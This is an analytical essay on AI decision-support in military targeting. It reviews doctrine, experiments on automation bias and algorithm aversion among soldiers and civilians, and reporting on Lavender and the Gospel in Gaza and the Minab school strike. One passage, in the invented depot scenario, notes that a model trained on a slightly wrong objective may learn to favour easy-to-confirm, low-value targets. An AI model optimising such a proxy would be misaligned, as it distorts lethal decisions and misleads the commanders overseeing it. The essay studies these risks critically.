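# Trust, control and predictability in military AI: how machines change the human role in decisions about force

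## What is left for a person to decide when a machine advises?

For decades, armed forces have used computers to help choose targets. Early programs applied fixed rules, so the same inputs always produced the same answer. For example, an operator would enter an aircraft's fuel load and speed, and the program would return its range. Newer programs learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) list tasks that militaries want these programs to do, including spotting vehicles and people in drone footage, estimating from someone's contacts whether he belongs to an armed group, and suggesting which weapon to use.

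Governments that field this software say that people still decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and added that AI can reduce work that takes hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with his statement. The two claims are in tension, because if software does in seconds what used to take a staff a day, people still make the final decision but no longer do much of the thinking that used to lead up to it.

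### Systems that advise and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers people targets, warnings or courses of action, which they may accept or reject. For example, a program might mark a truck on a map and wait for an officer to decide what to do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, as when a drone flies to an area, searches it and dives on any truck matching a stored profile. The two may use nearly identical recognition software, yet US policy treats them differently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only recommends.

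Three decision-support systems recur in the debate. The Maven Smart System combines many streams of data on one digital map, and the US military uses it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Lavender is an Israeli program that searches large databases for suspected combatants. The Gospel, also Israeli, recommends targets, mostly buildings.

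Nadibaidze and her co-authors distinguish software that describes (where the enemy's vehicles are), software that predicts (where they will probably be tomorrow) and software that prescribes (which vehicle to hit, and with which missile). Many products do all three. A user who receives a prescription has less left to work out than one who receives only a description.

Writers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each action, while a person *on* the loop supervises and can stop it. These terms are less precise than they look. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reporters who read the document found that it defines today's "human in the loop" systems as those in which a human *initiates* actions, and that it describes future systems in which AI initiates them "with human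 monitoring" (carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if software flags a building and an officer then presses a button, one could argue that either the software or the officer initiated the strike.

Neither phrase specifies how much time the person has or what the person knows. Many participants in the debate therefore call for meaningful human control, which means that people should understand enough, and have enough time and power to intervene, to direct a use of force and be accountable for it.

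### From detection to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of US targeting doctrine, describes the process into which this software fits. The process is a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of weapons, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment of the results. Deliberate targeting prepares strikes in advance, while dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

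The table simplifies this into seven steps, but in practice the steps overlap and staff repeat the legal check. The right-hand column draws on the uses that Nadibaidze and her co-authors describe, though no single system necessarily performs all of them.

| Step | What people do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Choose where to point sensors and what to look for | Scans video, satellite images and intercepts; flags detections |
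| Identify | Confirm what the object is and where it is | Combines reports from several sensors; attaches a confidence score |
| Rank | Put candidate targets in order of priority | Sorts candidates by score |
| Review | Check the law and the rules of engagement; estimate civilian harm | Marks protected sites; calculates expected damage for each weapon |
| Approve | Accept, reject or change the proposed list | Pairs targets with available aircraft and munitions |
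| Strike | Confirm the target again and carry out the order | Follows the target's movements; updates its position |
| Assess | Judge the damage and decide whether to strike again | Processes footage of the site |

Software entered this sequence mainly in the early steps, because that was where armies were short of people. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because it had too few analysts. The flow of information has grown since then. The reporter Katrina Manson counts more than 179 data feeds into Maven in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

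Two of the checks, vetting and validation, are easy to confuse. In *vetting*, intelligence agencies examine whether the description in a target's file is accurate. In *validation*, a board or similar body decides whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Every candidate needs validation. Vetting is optional, and the doctrine reserves it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity, since vetting everything would overload the agencies. An attack on a suspected rocket store therefore always needs a formal decision that such a target may be attacked, but it can go ahead without anyone outside the commander's own staff checking that the target really is a rocket store.

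Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, calling something a "target" does not authorize an attack, and a legal assessment must come before any engagement. That assessment includes a collateral-damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian casualties and destruction a strike would cause. The US Joint Chiefs forbid deciding such cases "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". When the expected harm exceeds a limit set for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

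### One invented target

Suppose an army is looking for rocket launchers near a town. The case and its numbers are invented, but its outline follows one that Rosen and Anderson-Samways use.

The staff have one surveillance drone to spare. Software recommends a district where earlier flights produced many detections, and they send it there. A second district gets no flight, so it yields no detections and will look quiet again next week.

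The recognition model finds three long shapes under netting at a farm depot and labels them launchers with a confidence of 0.82. The display hides anything below 0.70, a limit that an engineer and a staff officer agreed on months ago. The system then links the depot to an intercepted call between enemy commanders and to residents' posts about military trucks, so the screen now lists three sources. The call and the posts may refer to a convoy that passed on the main road, but by linking them to the depot, the software already treats them as evidence about these vehicles.

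The depot ranks second among the forty candidate targets on the list that morning. The system gives high scores to launchers and to targets it can easily confirm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model trained on a slightly wrong objective may learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

A clinic 400 metres away appears in a blue box, the colour Maven uses for no-strike zones (possible targets are yellow). The estimate for a small bomb is one civilian casualty. It is based on population data from before the fighting, so it would leave out any displaced families who moved into the depot's outbuildings last week.

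Then the vehicles start their engines. A targeting analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead, and the system returns one. That aircraft's bomb has a larger blast, so the estimate rises to four. The analyst takes this to the commander and a military lawyer.

They have a real decision to make, because they must weigh four expected civilian casualties against the chance that the launchers escape and fire on someone else, and no score settles that. They can refuse, wait, or ask for another look. But they are deciding only whether to strike this depot with this bomb, on the evidence in front of them. They never see the district that no drone covered, the detection at 0.68 that may have been the better target, or the other reading of the intercept, in which the call was about a different convoy. To find any of this, they would have to leave the screen and ask while the engines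 run.

### Approval and influence

Formal approval is the authority to say yes or no and the duty to answer for the decision. Actual influence is how much the outcome depends on that person's own judgement. An officer who approves every target scoring above 0.8 has full formal approval but almost no influence, because whoever designed the score has most of it. Nadibaidze and her co-authors report the common fear that commanders will become "rubber stamps". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations that he or she neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit.

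Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that AI systems that advise commanders "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They base this on how the systems work and do not measure how often it changes an outcome. Commanders have always received filtered information, though. Nadibaidze and her colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, and human analysts also drop leads, link the wrong reports and put their favourites first. Under US doctrine, the commander also acts at the start, by setting objectives, priorities and criteria for identification. Someone who writes those criteria carefully and knows how the software applies them may influence many strikes without looking at any of them.

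One difference when a machine advises is that fewer people handle the information before it reaches the commander. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did with a team of 20 what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Many of those 2,000 presumably did clerical work, but some could have noticed that families had moved into the outbuildings. A second difference is that a commander can ask an analyst why she linked the call to the depot, whereas there is often no usable explanation for a learned model's output. This is a problem of understandability, which is how far a person can grasp why a system produced a given output.

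Time pressure makes both problems worse. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool meant to produce options that quickly. Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

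Putting a person back into every step does not always help. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches and remains responsible. This suits a catapult launch, where the task hardly varies and everybody agrees on what success looks like. Deciding what is under the netting at a depot is a much less settled task, and weighing four lives against three launchers has no correct answer for a computer to find.

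### Trust, control and prediction

Three pressures act on the person who approves. The most studied is trust in the tool, which can go wrong in two directions.

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the officer approves the strike although the video in front of her shows tractors. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when nobody checks the outbuildings that the software did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects machine advice that is better than their own judgement or another person's. An officer shows it when she is sure she sees launchers and overrides a sound warning that they are farm machinery.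 Calibrated trust lies between the two, rising and falling with the system's reliability in the conditions at hand. Experiments have begun to measure where soldiers fall on this scale.

Pressure also comes from superiors, who want to keep control of decisions that could kill many civilians or widen a war. A shared digital map lets a distant headquarters see what the local commander sees. Mission command is the opposing practice, in which superiors state an intent and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

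The last is the need for predictability, meaning how well people can anticipate a system's actions and their effects in the conditions where it is used. A commander who cannot foresee how the software will behave in fog, or against an enemy who has changed camouflage, cannot sensibly decide how much to rely on it in those conditions.

These pressures conflict most clearly when a system works well. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People stop checking a system that is reliable enough to deserve trust, so they are less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

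Central control has a similar drawback. The 2018 doctrine sends decisions on the most sensitive strikes up to Washington, but for fleeting targets it also recommends giving authority to subordinate headquarters, because coordination takes too long. Moving the depot decision to a general two thousand kilometres away would give it to someone more senior who knows the town only from the screen.

Even improving a system can cause problems for the people who use it. The Pentagon planned from the start to keep retraining Maven's recognition algorithms on better data. A retrained model may make fewer mistakes overall but different ones, so an officer who spent six months learning where the old version failed would not know where the new one fails, even though the tool looks the same.

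## Do soldiers trust machine advice too much or too little?

To show that someone trusts a machine too much, a researcher needs to know how often the machine is right and what the person would have decided without it. War reports rarely include either. Experimenters therefore set tasks with known answers and have people answer before and after seeing the machine's advice.

Suppose participants judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, then see a machine's advice and can change their answer. A participant who starts with the right answer and drops it for wrong advice shows automation bias. One who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice may be showing algorithm aversion, though she may just be confident in her own judgment. If her first answer already agrees with the advice, the trial is no evidence of either. This matters a good deal for interpreting the best-known result on soldiers.

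### Nine thousand civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment of this kind on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In Russia and China they sampled only city dwellers. They ran the survey in 2022 and published the final journal article in 2024.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds to answer and less of the aircraft visible. After the first answer in each round, except in about a ninth of the rounds, a "team member" offered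 an opinion. The researchers presented this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so every kind of adviser was correct about half the time.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and did so about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. A human analyst described as well tested influenced them most, but when the adviser was described as still in training, an algorithm influenced them more than a human did. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even an algorithm still in training as less error-prone than a human at the same stage.

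Their main result concerns how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on its advice. They scored each person's background from two quiz questions, general exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and everyday AI products. They expected novices to be wary of AI, people with a little knowledge to rely on it too heavily, and well-informed people to fall somewhere in between. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Their model's predictions fit this pattern, as the chance of switching after AI advice is 20 percent for people with the lowest background, rises to 25 percent in the middle and drops to 16 percent at the top.

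One reason for caution about this curve is that it measures switching, which is only sometimes a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely more than the 2.5 expected by chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, especially from an adviser that the researchers have just described as well tested.

The other reason is that the right-hand end of the curve is based on very few people. Only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. In the 2023 preprint, a background score of *x* shifts the log-odds of switching (a scale on which statisticians add up influences on a probability) by 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*². This shift peaks at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and is back to zero at about 0.83. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary table, the formula gives a switching probability of roughly 19 percent, nearly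 the same as for complete novices. It gives 16 percent only at a score of 1.0, which nobody in that table reached. The raw switching rates, without the model's adjustments, peak much earlier, near the average score of 0.22.

A better test of calibration is whether people switch in the right direction. Horowitz and Kahn report this for participants who had done badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches that changed the outcome were improvements, as expected by chance. Among those with the most background, the share was close to 70 percent. This is more direct support than the curve for their view that knowledge helps.

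### West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 students in a compulsory international relations course, offered a little course credit, and received 236 completed surveys. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets agreed more often than the civilians that AI has many beneficial uses, and also that it is dangerous. When asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by seven. Yet when the researchers combined all the attitude questions into one trust score, the two groups scored almost the same, with 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians.

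Their behaviour differed much more, with cadets changing their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. (The rates are 14 and 23 percent in the paper's summary tables and 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text, but the ratio is similar.) Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, but it made hardly any difference to them whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Kahn and her co-authors take this as a sign of calibrated trust. That seems slightly generous, because the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Relying on such claims is sensible in an army whose test reports are honest, but it would not protect cadets from a system whose makers oversell it.

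The paper then gives two different pairs of rates for how often people followed wrong AI advice. A table lists 9.0 percent for civilians and 3.9 percent for cadets, while a regression model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI predicts 18.2 and 8.3 percent. Both analyses cover only the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a picture guide, but they use different denominators. The table's totals, 1,592 and 516, are about what one would expect if they include every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. The regression uses only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, so its rates are roughly twice as high.

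| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (assuming half) | about 18% | about 8% |
| Regression prediction | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
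| As a share of rounds with right advice (assuming half) | about 90% | about 89% |

The higher pair is more useful because it is closer to what a commander would want to know, which is how often wrong advice leads people into error. Even these rates are probably too low, because some people who received wrong advice had already given the same wrong answer and so could not be misled. If first answers were about as accurate as practice answers (52 percent right for civilians, 77 percent for cadets), then wrong advice led civilians to abandon a right answer about 35 percent of the time and cadets about 10 percent. These estimates are rough because practice had no time limit, but they would make the cadets compare even better with the civilians.

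A more serious problem is that the aversion figures must include people who were right from the start, saw the adviser agree, and kept their answer. Kahn and her co-authors define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and they write that they looked only at cases where the advice contradicted the first answer. But cadets got correct advice in about 258 of the easier rounds, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, cadets would have started with the wrong answer at least 89 percent of the time, on a two-way choice that they had got right 77 percent of the time in practice.

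The results therefore don't support the conclusion that nearly half of cadets reject good machine advice. They also don't support the paper's findings that cadets and civilians were equally averse and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Measuring aversion would require knowing how many people began with a wrong answer, received right advice and kept the wrong answer.

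The result on automation bias holds up better, though its cause is less clear. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, which makes bad advice easier to spot. The groups still differ after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but the regression shows no effect of AI background, which weakens the case for crediting the cadets' technical education. It also has no squared term, so it cannot test the curve from the earlier study. Kahn and her co-authors place the cadets further along that curve, towards good calibration. But the cadets' average background score, on a slightly different weighting, was 0.41, which is almost exactly where the fitted curve peaks.

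The cadets also answered three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become familiar, and the civilians came from nine countries. Nobody received training as part of the experiment, although Defense One (2026), a US defence news site, reported the study as showing that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. West Point may teach this scepticism, or it may admit people who already have it. Kahn and her colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

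### Two thousand Israeli soldiers and a strike to approve

Unlike recognising an aircraft, deciding whether to approve a strike that will probably kill civilians often has no right answer, so people may treat a machine's advice about it differently. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, examines such decisions and was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

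Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler wrote their project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, before they had results. The plan compares how participants assess intelligence about a target when it comes from an AI system and when it comes from human analysts. The researchers left open which source soldiers would trust more. Soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer people because they worry about AI's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

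In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. He and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias. He notes that legal and ethical writers have repeated the opposite assumption so often, usually without data, that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom", but he cautions that his own result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

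The researchers also tested whether showing people more information helps. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and prompted more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that the extra detail eliminated the gap between machine and human sources. According to a commenter on Schneier's post who cited the paper's figures, the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. If so, the feature showed soldiers the evidence behind a recommendation rather than how the software had weighed it. And if the source data appeared only in the second experiment, some of the change could come from differences between the two groups of participants.

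Greater acceptance may mean that explanations help, but it doesn't show that soldiers' trust is better calibrated. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an officer reviews 100 machine recommendations, of which 60 are sound and 40 are mistakes. She approves 50 without source data and 65 with it. If the extra 15 are all sound, she is now using the system better. If they are all mistakes, the source data has made bad recommendations more convincing. Her approval rate is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to plant some recommendations that the source data contradicts and see whether soldiers approve fewer of those while approving more of the rest.

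The same reasoning limits the finding of no automation bias. The experiment can show that soldiers approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine than when it came from human analysts, but they could still have approved too many in both cases. We can't tell whether they relied on the machine too much without also knowing how accurate it was. Their preference for human sources would count as algorithm aversion only if the machine's advice was better.

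The experiment is evidence against the view that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends simply because a computer recommended it. It is also the only one of these studies with a large sample of military personnel and a realistic targeting screen. However, a survey about an imaginary strike encourages cautious answers, because participants who refuse to risk civilian lives look responsible and face no consequences for refusing.

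### Labels on a rifle sight

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied machine advice that bore much more directly on the decision to shoot. They tested officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024, 54 in August and another 27 in September. Each cadet played a gunner operating a remote weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where some civilians carry arms. In each of twelve clips, lasting about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced a rifle, handgun, camera or phone. The cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse or let the clip run out.

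Some clips carried text labels like those from object-recognition software. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, some correct and some incorrect, to see whether they would change what the cadets did. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry behind such work, that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a machine.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage had been too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the September round. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still made no significant difference. An earlier pilot by the same group had suggested some influence, but the larger study did not confirm it.

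They conclude that such labels probably matter little in simple situations where people trust their own eyes. Their results suggest this is a bit too reassuring, because cadets judged poorly by eye in one situation. By the model's estimate for the clear footage, when the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, cadets chose correctly 94 percent of the time if he held a rifle but only 32 percent if he held a camera. That means they shot about two-thirds of the men with cameras, and in the blurred footage they shot about four-fifths. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. Cadets also stayed confident in their wrong decisions.

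(The paper also states that cadets did better when the right choice was to hold fire, with 96 percent correct, than when it was to shoot, with 69 percent, and suggests that they hesitated to pull the trigger. That is hard to square with the model. A caption describes these figures as broken down by what the participant decided, and on that reading they fit: nearly all decisions to hold fire were right, and about three in ten decisions to shoot were wrong.)

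Good advice could have helped a lot, but there was no clear sign that it did. This could reflect algorithm aversion or just the small sample. With blurred footage of the rifle and camera clips, the model's estimate for correct decisions is 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. That 17-point difference would be a large and very strange effect if it were real, but with 27 participants it was not statistically significant. The study was therefore too small to rule out a difference of ten points.

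Many cadets said that after noticing one wrong label, they stopped trusting the rest, including correct ones. The researchers see this as evidence that trust in AI is fragile. But half the labels in the experiment were wrong, so cadets who learned to ignore them had calibrated their trust rather well. The researchers recommend that future experiments set the software's accuracy at about 80 percent.

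### When people give way

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied far too much on a robot's advice in an experiment. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one image again without its marker and had to say which it had been and whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decision in most of those cases, which made them much less accurate.

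The participants were civilians, so the experiment cannot show how trained soldiers would behave. The task also strongly encouraged deference, because the marker had disappeared by the time the robot gave its advice and participants could check that advice only against a fading memory. In the easier rounds at West Point, by contrast, a cadet who doubted the advice could check the aircraft's features against the guide.

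Other studies survey officers about what they would trust. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) is a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which respondents judge descriptions that differ in several features at once so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Kahn and colleagues cite it together with an earlier survey of cadets, and conclude that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Such surveys are useful for predicting what officers will support in a policy debate, but they are weaker evidence of what officers would do with a recommendation on the screen. In the West Point study, cadets and civilians had almost the same trust scores but behaved quite differently.

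### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Who decided | The decision | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Friendly or enemy aircraft | In easier rounds | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice, more often when the task was harder |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The same | Yes, in the rounds analysed | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians |
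| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve a strike or not | Better with source data | Fewer approvals when the source was a machine |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | Shoot or hold fire | Yes, by watching the clip | No significant effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Kill or spare, from memory | No | Most gave way when the robot disagreed |

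The studies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest causes. Comparing conditions within a single experiment gives stronger evidence.

The ability to check the advice seems to matter most. Across the table, deference was heaviest where nobody could check anything. Results within the experiments also support this. Horowitz and Kahn found more switching in the harder rounds, and the Israeli soldiers treated machine and human sources more alike once they could see more of the evidence. The Australian cadets said that labels affected them more when the footage was blurred, although their decisions did not clearly show it.

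This also limits how far the encouraging West Point result extends. Kahn and her co-authors left the harder rounds out of their test for automation bias because participants sometimes could not verify the answer, so the rate of about 8 percent comes from a task in which the correct answer was on the screen. That was the right choice for measuring errors cleanly, but much military advice concerns things the user cannot verify, such as what is under a net or why two men telephoned each other.

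The evidence on stakes comes mainly from the Israeli experiments, where the preference for human sources was strongest when more civilians would probably die. Shereshevsky links this to wider research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people hesitate to rely on machines when much depends on the decision. The effect of distrust also depends on the task. When an officer approves or rejects strikes recommended by a machine, rejecting is the cautious choice, so distrust leads to fewer attacks. If the software warns, for example, that a building is a clinic, the same distrust could lead to more attacks. None of these experiments tested how soldiers respond when a machine advises against a strike they already favour.

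These studies provide the least evidence about time pressure, the factor people mention most. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds combined shorter deadlines with hidden features, so it is unclear which made people switch. Several Australian cadets found the 20-second clips slow and felt no urgency.

The biggest gap in the research concerns machines that are usually right. At West Point, in the nine-country survey and in the Australian clips, the advice was right only about half the time, which gave researchers many errors to study in a short session. However, in Lyell and Coiera's review, consistently accurate systems produced more automation bias, and advice that is wrong half the time cannot build the same confidence. These designs also give participants advice to accept or reject, so they capture errors of commission but miss errors of omission. The sessions were also short. The West Point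 cadets judged ten aircraft and the Australians twelve clips, whereas an operator might go through forty targets at the end of a night shift with a system that has been right all week.

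## Why do reports from Gaza and Iran describe over-reliance?

The experiments so far put one person in front of a screen for a few minutes. Evidence about over-reliance in actual wars comes from participants and later investigators who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. The two main cases are Israel's bombing of Gaza from October 2023 and the US missile strike that destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. The sources describe different failures, although writers often cite both cases as examples of people obeying a machine. Israeli officers say they approved software's suggestions with hardly any checking. At Minab, an old database entry listed a school as part of a naval base, and nobody corrected it during the target's review.

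### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Well before this war, the Israeli military was proud of how fast it could produce targets. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new machine had produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. In November 2023, *A mass assassination factory*, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, reported that the Gospel was generating targets at great speed. It cited the military's count of 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. Thatiis not comparable with Kochavi's figures, which count targets produced, because it counts targets attacked, including many that analysts had prepared before the war.

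Abraham's second investigation, *Lavender* (April 2024), is based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 percent had such links. The officers said the army then let them adopt the lists without examining why the software had picked a person.

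One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and that, as a human, he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss a policeman, a fighter's brother, or a man who shared a fighter's nickname or now used a fighter's old phone. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked such people.

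The 20 seconds covered only the decision to accept a person as a target. Finding him, choosing a bomb and estimating the civilian deaths came afterwards, though Abraham's sources describe those steps as loose too. The 20-second figure is also one officer's recollection of his own routine, and nobody has published logs that would show how typical he was.

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. According to descriptions of the formal Israeli process, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers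 also revise the suggestions in a target room before a commander decides.

Some of these claims are compatible. An army can have a rule that requires an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. But the claims about whether Lavender scores people contradict each other. *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, supports Abraham on this point, describing Lavender as giving a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. The Post's sources also said that when the military ran out of prepared targets, it used the Gospel to refill the list so that the bombing could continue, and that people inside the army argued over whether the resulting intelligence was good enough. The military replied that such tools had made a human-led process more accurate and had reduced harm to civilians.

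Some scholars read the Post's account as placing the fault in the error rates that commanders accepted, rather than in the deference of the officers who used the tools. By Abraham's numbers, if one in ten of 37,000 marked people had no real link to an armed group, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. This figure is rough, because the 90 percent accuracy figure came from a single early sample, and Israel did not attack everyone on the list. A commander who knows this and adopts the list anyway has decided to tolerate one wrong name in ten, which is different from overestimating the software.

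That decision may be much worse than automation bias, but it is a different fault and needs a different remedy. Better training might reduce automation bias, but teaching junior officers to be sceptical would achieve little if their commander has already accepted the errors and written the approval rule to allow for them.

### An old record at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been inside the base. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The New York Times (2026) found other visible changes. The watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt,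 and blue and pink walls.

The fullest account of how the building became a target is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon inquiry, who said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the number of munitions and the complete list of the dead were still unknown in July.

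The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the country responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

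Officials cited by Bloomberg describe an accumulation of small failures, starting with the database. People briefed by investigators told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had coded the building as a military target. Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates. For years, the agency had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

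At least one analyst had noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it as early as 2019, Bloomberg reported, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. Democratic senators wrote in a letter that the military reviewed the site several more times in later years and still did not update the database (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They relied on press reports, so the letter is not independent confirmation. Another senator asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). That question matters because the analyst may have done everything the job required, yet a note that the site now looks like a school protects nobody unless a procedure carries it to the people building the strike list.

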